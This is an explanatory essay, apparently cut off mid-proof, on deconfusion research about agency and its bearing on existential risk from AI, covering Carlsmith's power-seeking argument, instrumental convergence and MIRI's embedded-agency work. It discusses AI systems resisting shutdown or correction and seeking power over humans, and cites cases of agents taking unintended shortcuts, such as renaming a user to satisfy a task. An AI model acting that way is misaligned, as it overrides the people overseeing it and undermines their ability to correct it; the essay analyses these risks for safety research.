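# Deconfusion research on agency and its use in choosing strategies against existential risk from AI

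## What do agency, deconfusion and existential risk from AI mean?

Deconfusion research on agency is a branch of AI safety that tries to work out what it means for a machine to pursue goals, in terms clear enough to reason with. This matters in practice because developers, regulators and researchers have to choose safety measures for AI systems they call agents, without an agreed test of whether a system is one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure the pursuit of goals objectively.

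The gap already shows in regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies that bear on this risk. They looked for eight properties, including agency, and rated the evidence for agency in systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence's quality, not a probability. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and gives an example of how a definition could be too narrow. If regulators reserved the term for systems at autonomy Level 4 or 5, they would exclude Level 3 systems, which already use tools and carry out multi-step plans.

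The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* says that artificial agency has a "long and discordant history", and the index, a catalogue of 30 agent products, uses four working criteria: autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the world, and generality. These are enough to decide which products to include, but a safety team needs a concept of agency that gives grounds for predicting what a system will do when somebody tries to correct it or switch it off. The choice of strategy depends on such predictions. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sketches some futures in which it is sensible not to build the most advanced systems at all, and others in which those systems are closer to tools and attention should go to different dangers.

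### Existential risk and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, even if they survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, loss of control, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

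Uuk and colleagues call an AI system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Under this definition, a system that pursues no objectives is neither. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment more loosely, as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. This definition still applies to a system without goals. A developer's choice of definition therefore partly determines whether the question of agency arises. Alignment is distinct from control, since sufficient safeguards might keep even a misaligned system in check.

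### Agents and the loop they act in

An agent is a system that chooses its actions because it expects them to further a goal, or that observers can describe well in this way. A goal is a target state, or a ranking of states from better to worse, that guides the choice. Agency is the property, or set of properties, that makes a system an agent, and most writers think it comes in degrees.

Other uses of these words are common. In software engineering, "agentic" describes a type of product, whereas philosophers who write about agency are concerned with intentional action and its mental causes. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) recommends that engineers keep this difference in mind. Older definitions from AI research are looser than either. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1995 textbook that defines an agent as anything that can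 be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It also reports a complaint that such definitions leave terms like "perception", "action" and "goal" undefined. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that each of seven leading definitions of an agent includes goals, but that there is deep disagreement about what goals are.

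The mathematics of agency is more settled than the vocabulary. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a loop between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent receives a noisy, partial observation of the world's state and then takes an action. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance.

In this loop, a policy is a rule π(*a* | *h*) that gives the probability of each possible next action *a* after the history *h*, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A world model is the agent's account of which states of its surroundings produce which observations, and how actions change those states. A utility function *u* gives each possible course of events τ a number, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Given a policy, the world model implies a probability P(τ) for every course of events, and the policy's expected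 utility is the sum of P(τ) × *u*(τ) over all of them. An expected utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery drone scores 1 if the pizza arrives and 0 if it does not, and its world model implies a 90% chance of success by one route and 70% by another. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.7, so a drone that maximises expected utility takes the first route. But the world may not behave as the model implies. Levine points out that the same drone could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a harmless goal does not make it safe. If its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. A bad goal and a false world model are separate faults, and someone who sees only the pizza on the highway cannot tell which one caused it.

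Every device with inputs and outputs, even a vending machine, has a policy in this sense. The dispute about agency concerns what underlies the policy. It also concerns goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour is aimed at a goal, rather than skill. A weak chess program that loses every game may be aimed at winning as much as a strong one.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model

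Three systems bring out where intuitions hold and where they give way.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model on a long software task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Room temperature | Position on the board | Instructions, files, test results |
| Can do | Switch heating on or off | Make a legal move | Write text, edit code, run programs |
| Seems to aim at | The set temperature | Winning | A working program, a passed test or a user's approval |
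| World model | None of its own | The rules of chess | Disputed |

Levine puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency that rises through the chess engine to human beings, who choose their goals, revise them and pursue them for years. Others don't count the thermostat as an agent at all, for three different reasons. Miehling and colleagues exclude it because it cannot adapt when its actions start to produce different results. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and never appraises what a reading means. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List argues that mechanics explains everything a thermostat does, and by some standards more simply, so talk of its beliefs and desires over-interprets it. All three reasons rule out the thermostat, but they lead to different verdicts on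 a chess engine.

A chess engine searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves agency for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and select the one that best serves their goals. The engine seems to meet this definition, at least if a board counts as a world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing. List is not persuaded, because one can also describe the engine as a fixed rule that takes each position to a unique next one, and this seems to explain its play equally well without mentioning choice. He acknowledges in a footnote that if stating the rule requires the engine's own scoring function, the goal may still be part of the description.

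A chess engine pursues its goal with superhuman skill but threatens nobody, because its goal and competence are limited to the game. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that people more readily ascribe agency to systems that adapt across many environments.

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. They then train it to follow instructions, and they connect it to tools so that it can read files, change code, run tests and react to the results. Researchers track progress by the "time horizon", the length of task at which a system succeeds about half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Levine reports that the horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

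Such a model's aim is much less clear. It might be to do what the user meant, to pass the tests, or to do whatever earned high scores in training. These coincide in ordinary work but differ when a shortcut is available. Miehling and colleagues cite an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. One observer may see a system that pursued the wrong goal, another a system that poorly understood what names are for, and a third a text predictor that produced a plausible next step and had no goal at all.

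Researchers are divided in much the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, but that later training typically makes it so. According to List, sceptics object that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which is evidence against its having stable beliefs of any kind. He responds with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate internal beliefs could be very useful for predicting text, so training might produce them as a by-product. Whether it has done so is then largely an empirical question. Another objection is that many such systems act only when prompted. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. This comparison is easier to accept for systems that stay active for longer.

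### What deconfusion means

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, popularized the term "deconfusion". In a MIRI research update, Nate Soares (2018) described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Demski (2021), in *Deconfusion*, notes that the word is used narrowly for the branch of alignment research described in that update and broadly for the same kind of work on any subject.

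Soares's example is infinity. He says that as a child he had only muddled thoughts about it, as did the best mathematicians of 1700. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, for instance, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. Galileo had found a related puzzle. Every whole number has exactly one square, so there should be as many squares as numbers, yet most numbers are not squares, so there should be fewer. He concluded that "more", "less" and "equal" do not apply to infinite quantities.

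Between 1874 and 1884, Georg Cantor found a definition under which they do. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight objects to the endless list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can put the new objects in places 0 to 7 and move each number *n* to place *n* + 8. This pairs each member of the enlarged collection with a different whole number and leaves none over, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original. In Cantor's notation, 8 + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀, where ℵ₀ (aleph-null) is the size of the collection of whole numbers.

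Infinity minus infinity, by contrast, has no single value. If you remove the whole numbers from 8 upwards, eight remain, but if you remove the even numbers, infinitely many remain. The step to 8 = 0 is therefore invalid. The new concept explains why the child's question about subtraction has no answer. It also supports discoveries that nobody could have stated clearly before, such as Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers. People other than Cantor can learn it too, as Soares could by the age of twenty.

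Soares thinks AI safety still lacks concepts of this quality. To keep a very powerful system safe, people must aim its optimization, its search for whatever scores best, at tasks they choose. But Soares admits that if he were pressed to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense, and he takes this as a sign that he is still confused.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, reasoned about an abstract board and not about the world. For Soares, this is one intuitive reason not to fear that such a system would take over, however much computing power it had. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It cannot require an exact description of reality, because ancient humans reasoned well without suspecting that physical equations existed. Perhaps it requires a small internal representation of the whole world, but then it is unclear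 why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should qualify when a chessboard does not. Soares has no answer and suspects that the questions themselves are confused. The problem is pressing for language models that work on real software, because nobody can say exactly what separates them from a harmless system like Deep Blue.

Deconfusion differs from gathering data. The time horizon is a useful measurement, but, as Levine notes, it tracks agency without defining goals or beliefs, and more measurements of the same kind would not define them either. Data can still be indispensable. As a historical parallel, Soares describes how Michael Faraday, guided by an intuition he could not formalise, filled hundreds of pages with observations of electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed their content in three lines.

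Deconfusion also differs from building a product. Soares values a result for the confusion it removes, not the engineering power it brings, although his colleagues do write software to test their intuitions. This makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. They can test whether a product works, and other mathematicians could check Cantor's proofs, but Soares conceded in 2018 that the case for his institute's results rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

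Anyone deciding how much weight to give such research therefore needs to answer three questions. Why does agency matter to the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe? What definitions, theorems and measurements does the research produce? Which choices between safety strategies would change if people understood agency better?

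## Which steps of the AI risk argument depend on agency?

The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe has many versions. Joseph Carlsmith split his version into six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can check which would fail if advanced AI were not an agent.

### Six premises about powerful planners

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith calls a system with all three an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically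 aware).

Agentic planning is close to plain agency, and its requirements are fairly weak. A system only has to resemble a planner closely enough that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It need not maximise expected utility, store its objective as an explicit formula or keep the same objective from one task to the next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, because the model does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

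The table shows the probability that Carlsmith gave each premise in 2021, assuming all the earlier premises are true. It also shows the May 2023 estimates of a group of superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), taken from *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023).

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Use of planning and strategic awareness |
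|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 80% | Both, by definition |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | Both, because the reasons weaken if other systems do the work equally well |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Both, because the fault lies in the system's objectives |
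| Harmful power-seeking: some deployed APS systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Both, because the system must see what power would achieve and plan to get it |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | Indirect, because planners can resist correction |
| Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | None, because this is a judgement of value |

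Five of the six premises therefore depend on agency, and the incentives premise is almost entirely about it. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems: they would be useful, training them might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and planning might emerge even if designers didn't seek it. He puts most weight on usefulness, but cautiously, because people have often predicted that a machine would need whatever abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks their record is poor. A company might also automate a chief executive's planning with several narrow systems that separately propose plans, predict earnings and predict whether judges would find a plan legal. None of these systems would be an APS system on its own, though the combination might be. He would be substantially reassured if APS systems turned out not to be especially useful.

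The alignment premise depends on agency because only a system with objectives can have faulty ones. In the premises about damage and disempowerment, agency explains why humans might not be able to contain the problem. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Carlsmith warns that "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He considers dropping the abstractions and simply predicting that some AI systems will cause catastrophes, but he would still need a reason to expect that. The best reason he knows is that planners with very different objectives would all find power useful, which applies only to systems that plan. The argument can also mislead if the meaning of "agentic planning" shifts partway through. A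 reader who interprets the term loosely when judging whether people will build such systems, and strictly when judging whether the systems would seek power, will find both claims easier to accept and assign too high a probability to catastrophe.

### The arithmetic

Multiplying the original estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Suppose a reader accepts all of them except the one for incentives, because she expects narrow tools to do most valuable work, and lowers it to 30%. The product becomes

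0.65 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. A reader who keeps the 80% for incentives but doubts that such systems would seek power, and so adopts the superforecasters' 25% for that premise, also arrives at about 2%. With both doubts together, the result is 0.7%.

These products cover only the futures in which every premise holds. Carlsmith points out that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and that systems that don't meet his definition might seek power too. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

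Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for the separate premises gives only about 0.2%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how the question is asked. They thought APS systems were more likely than he did, and the incentives stronger. They differed from him mainly on whether such systems would do great damage, whether humans would lose control as a result, and how bad that would be. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him and partly because he regards the last premise as more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. When he joined the AI developer Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment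 than the typical view there.

The time horizons of AI systems have also lengthened greatly since 2021. Treating the feasibility premise as nearly certain now, and keeping his other five original numbers, gives about 8%.

### Would an agent seek power whatever its goal?

The premises on alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking draw on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same intermediate aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It could calculate more digits with more computers and none if it were switched off, so it has a reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from interfering, even without any hostility towards them. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses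 are true, people cannot count on a superintelligent machine to share their values, but they can predict that it will seek power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that this reasoning conflates. The Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis says that power, technology and resources would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent, and the Instrumental Convergence Thesis says that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible in some cases but too easy to establish. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside, then power is useful by definition. Birthday candles with no downside would be useful too, but that is no reason to fear that a machine will hoard them.

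Only the claim that an agent will pursue something predicts its behaviour, and that claim doesn't follow from the thing being useful to the agent. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

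Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us. He treats her utility function as a random draw from all possible ones and assumes that she maximises expected utility. He asks whether, given *n* options, she is more likely to pick some of them than 1/*n*. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her current desires and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. A bias here means only that Sia picks an option with probability above 1/*n*, which may still be less than half the time. He concludes that instrumental rationality supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

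Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even the claim that agents would pursue power is too weak for the risk argument, which needs agents that pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Money would serve many of his own goals, and he pursues it, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

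Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), whose theorems Thorstad examines, approach this by counting the ways to assign rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a simplified example, a patient agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of two other states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward lies in a state the agent can reach only if it keeps running, so it avoids shutdown in two thirds of the cases.

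Thorstad objects by changing how shutdown appears in the model. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. Once the agent enters this network, it can never leave. If the example has three such states, one of them has the highest reward in three fifths of the assignments, so most agents would now choose to enter the network. Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then the danger is easy to remove. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value all the idle states about equally, but then counting states no longer shows that it would resist shutdown. The objection leaves the mathematics intact, but it shows that applying the theorems to real machines depends on how the modeller divides up the possible outcomes.

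For the claim about pursuit to hold, an agent's goals must be large enough to make gaining power worth the effort. Calculating π is large enough because it never ends, unlike a milk delivery, which takes minutes. The agent must also plan, using a model that covers the relevant part of the world, which AlphaGo's model does not. And it must be rational enough to act on its conclusions. A system that abandons plans halfway, or whose aims change with each prompt, might recognise that power would help but never pursue it. Even these conditions are not sufficient, because the agent may have other values that rule out taking power by force, as the bank example shows.

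*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but gives no general figure for how much more often a random agent would choose more power over less. According to the paper, the exact figure hardly matters, because even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent is more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands near certainty. But the paper also acknowledges that the most interesting probability is that the agent would seek power over humanity when success is unlikely and failure is costly, and that calculating it requires well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it would face.

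Another reply is that developers will not choose goals at random. One participant in the discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* agrees that nobody has an economic incentive to build an AI that kills everybody, but argues that developers can gain money and prestige by building one that has desires about the future and finds unconventional ways to fulfil them. In this participant's view, only such an AI could found companies or run research projects. Power is most useful for large-scale goals like these. This reply answers Gallow better than any dispute over his calculations, and he already concedes that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task. It answers Thorstad less well, because developers who can choose ambitious goals for an AI may also be able to give it scruples.

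The next dispute is whether they can instil them reliably. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. He argues that systems that understand human instructions so well are unlikely to make such a crude mistake. His test shows what a model writes when someone asks about an obviously monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave after training that rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted, because a system can understand an instruction and still pursue something else. Thorstad accepts that small errors of this kind occur. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful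 it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that such errors will grow into indifference to the fate of humanity.

Some people have also told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face few drawbacks in acquiring power, so even modest benefits would justify the effort. He replies that a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, and we know nothing about what Sia wants. His reply is less convincing for delay and the risk of failure, because these matter to most agents with something to achieve, and greater ability reduces them.

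Carlsmith's premise about harmful power-seeking is also weaker than the thesis that Gallow and Thorstad attack. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power in some situations, not that most possible agents do so in most situations. Gallow and Thorstad have shown that the premise can't be derived from rationality alone. Whether it is true depends on which goals real systems acquire, which is partly an empirical question.

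### Three routes to power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways in which AI could come to have power over people. An AI might seek power as a means to some other goal, as instrumental convergence describes; it might want power for its own sake; or it might end up with power without aiming at it, for instance because humans handed it over.

The routes require different amounts of agency. An AI that seeks power as a means must have a goal and work out that power would help achieve it. An AI that wants power for its own sake doesn't need that reasoning. If training always rewarded it for accumulating resources, it might come to want as many as possible, much as people often enjoy status without asking what it is for. This route, which Carlsmith leaves aside, avoids Gallow's objections because the desire is no longer a random draw, but it needs a separate argument that training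 produces such a desire.

An AI can gain power without aiming at it, or having any goals. Ngo's example is a program that trades very successfully on the stock market without understanding what its trades do to society. Its owners might give it more and more money to manage, and other firms might copy it, until few people had any real say over where investment went. The program would not resist being switched off, but people's dependence on it would make switching it off difficult.

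### Catastrophes without an AI agent

Misuse is the clearest case of a risk that doesn't require the machine to be an agent, because a human can supply the goals and the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and its makers chose the target and the method. A government or a small group could similarly use a far more capable system to design weapons, break into infrastructure or keep a population under permanent control. Carlsmith also counts AI-powered authoritarianism and misuse by power-seeking people among the threats he cares about.

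The people and the machine together form an agent, so agency is still present, but the remedies differ from those for a machine that is an agent by itself. Aligning the machine with its operator would not help if the operator is the problem, whereas access controls, criminal law and surveillance of unusual purchases might. Human direction also leaves traces, such as messages and payments, and a person can supervise only so many systems at once. Both constraints would matter less if the machines could plan for themselves.

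Institutional failure doesn't require malice either. A military command might let a system that only classifies sensor readings trigger a nuclear response, because waiting for an officer seems too slow. If the classifier mistook a flock of birds for missiles, it could cause a catastrophe without pursuing any goal. Carlsmith argues that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to limit, because it cannot exceed the power they already have and they will not resist losing it. This is a good reason to expect fewer catastrophes of this kind, but it assumes that humans have time to respond and are willing to. The first assumption fails if a single decision is irreversible, and the second fails if every organisation fears falling behind its rivals.

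Human influence might also shrink gradually while AI systems do just what people ask of them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, challenge the usual assumption that an AI is safe if it follows human intentions. They argue that the AI's own advice helps to form those intentions. Each recommendation draws attention to some options and away from others. People then choose from a narrower range, and the system learns from those choices what to recommend next. They may still feel in control, because that feeling is a poor guide to whether they are.

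In simple simulations, Mitelut and colleagues found that chance biases in truthful, non-coercive advice could grow over time. When the AI could also affect people's values, it changed them drastically even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than that of other forces. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how fast it would operate among real people, who argue with one another and sometimes distrust machines. Mitelut and colleagues make the stronger claim that systems optimising for satisfying human preferences will tend to reshape those preferences, because that eventually becomes the easiest way to satisfy them. This does not require the AI to seek power, but it does seem to require an optimiser, and so some agency, unlike the simpler process in which advice narrows choices and those choices shape later advice.

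If advanced AI never became an agent, almost none of the 5% risk that Carlsmith calculated would remain, because his estimate excludes AI that empowers the wrong people and misalignment that causes a catastrophe without power-seeking. The risks from misuse and institutional failure would remain in full, along with the part of the gradual loss of influence that needs no optimiser. Neither Carlsmith nor the superforecasters estimated these remaining risks, so the share of the total that would remain depends on the reader's own estimate. A reader who puts them at 2% and accepts Carlsmith's 5% for power-seeking would conclude that a little under 30% of the total remains. With the superforecasters' 1% for power-seeking, about two thirds would remain.

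## What is deconfusion research on agency meant to produce?

Checking the premises about agency in the risk argument requires knowing which systems are agents and how that affects what they will do. Deconfusion research aims to supply this knowledge through a definition, tests and theorems. The definition would separate systems that pursue goals from those that merely turn inputs into outputs. Tests, such as a list of examples that any definition has to classify correctly, would show which definitions to reject. Theorems would link the definition to behaviour, for instance by proving that any system with a certain property will resist shutdown under certain conditions. Researchers could then also state the alignment problem exactly. Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", but thinks researchers cannot yet do this for alignment.

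Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) would also accept results that aren't mathematical: a breakdown of the concept into simpler informal parts, a list of agreed examples with different degrees of goal-directedness, or a list of properties that explain people's intuitions about goals. Shimi's programme with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman started from what people already mean when they say that something has a goal, whereas MIRI's older programme started from the mathematical theory of ideal agents and looked for where it breaks down.

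### MIRI's agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out three challenges for people who build machines smarter than themselves: making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They gave most space to reliability because it offered the most questions that mathematicians could start on immediately.

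Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could establish reliability. In one experiment, a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted developers to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system works until somebody designs it, but theorists can study the problem in advance.

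Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate the kind of understanding they want. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while neither player's move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idea explains what a practical program's shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of intelligent action in the real world. They concede that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but they argue that some insights have to come first when a mistake could cost lives. The comparison makes the project look a little easier than it is, because Shannon already had the rules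 of chess and a definition of checkmate, while most of the work in explaining real-world action is finding their equivalents.

MIRI presented the agenda with six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014). In *New paper* (July 2016), it announced that it would spend about half its time on a new agenda for machine learning. It renamed the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from the new one, and that name now covers the wider search for a mathematical theory of agents.

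### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) regrouped MIRI's research problems around a contrast between two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than the world, can study and alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything else.

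Existing theory describes Alexei well. The best-known example of such an agent is AIXI, an ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can never be part of the worlds it reasons about. Real machines are in Emmy's position, and Demski and Garrabrant sort her difficulties into four overlapping problems: modelling the world, delegating to successors, keeping her own parts from working against one another, and making decisions.

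**World models.** A standard learner starts with a collection of hypotheses and discards those the evidence contradicts. Its guarantees mostly assume that the collection includes the truth, but Emmy's mind is too small to hold even one complete description of her world. A correct description would not be enough either if she couldn't work out its consequences. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out, but a real reasoner might know the whole design and still have to guess.

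MIRI's main result on this problem is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory requires beliefs that no series of bets could exploit for a guaranteed profit. Only a reasoner that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can meet this standard, so logical induction requires beliefs to withstand only the bets that somebody could work out quickly. Soares regards logical induction as a clue to how such reasoning works rather than a full answer.

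An agent's goal can also become unclear when its model of the world changes. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, which its designers defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If it then adopts a better theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, somebody has to specify what counts as diamond in the new model.

**Delegation.** Emmy may want to build a more capable successor, or improve herself. She cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if she could, it would not be smarter than she is. She would like to argue that its reasoning is sound because it reasons as she does and her own reasoning is sound. But results from the 1930s by Kurt Gödel and others show that a formal system that reasons in this way becomes inconsistent. Agents that instead trust their future selves without any reason can put off a task forever on the grounds that they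 will do it later. The successor's task of helping Emmy is no easier. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to helping a toddler who may be too confused to have consistent goals, and who will seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions.

Emmy also has to describe what she wants, and a strong optimiser magnifies any small error in the description. One partial remedy is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. Suppose people trust a pool of actions on average, so that the expected error in the score of a randomly chosen action is at most *c*. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of the pool. In the worst case all the error lies in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. The guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more selective. If *c* is 1, the limit is 10 when it chooses from the top 10% and 100 when it chooses from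 the top 1%. The guarantee also depends on having a trusted pool, and a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

Parts of an agent can have conflicting aims. An agent that builds houses might start a subprogram that optimises only the stairs, even at the expense of the rest of the house. A search through many possible programs might also turn up a learned optimiser with an aim that nobody chose. Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical reason not to rely on testing alone to find such faults. Suppose that a program of length *L* is safe when it prints 1 and causes a catastrophe when it prints 0. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such delay grows with *L* faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable testing schedule is long enough for every length. Even divided by the number of programs to get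 an average, the delay still grows faster than any such function. This result concerns arbitrary code that the tester cannot understand, and even partial insight into a program's workings changes the problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

The problem of making decisions sounds like the easiest of the four, but it produces the strangest result. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. To choose, it has to compare what would happen if it took each bill. But the agent is part of the world, so its choice is one more fact about the world, and if it knows its own program well enough, it may be able to work out what it will do. The question of what would happen if it did something else is then about an impossible event. The usual formula for conditional probability gives no answer. If *A* is an action that the agent is certain not to take, then

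P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*) = 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent can also get a definite answer that leads it to take the $5. They describe two short programs, an agent and a universe, that have access to each other's code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

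This rule seems cautious, since the agent takes the smaller bill only after proving that doing so gets it more money. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument below uses two facts from formal logic. The first is that an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The second is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove □*S* → *S* ("if *S* is provable, then *S* is true"), then it can prove *S* itself.

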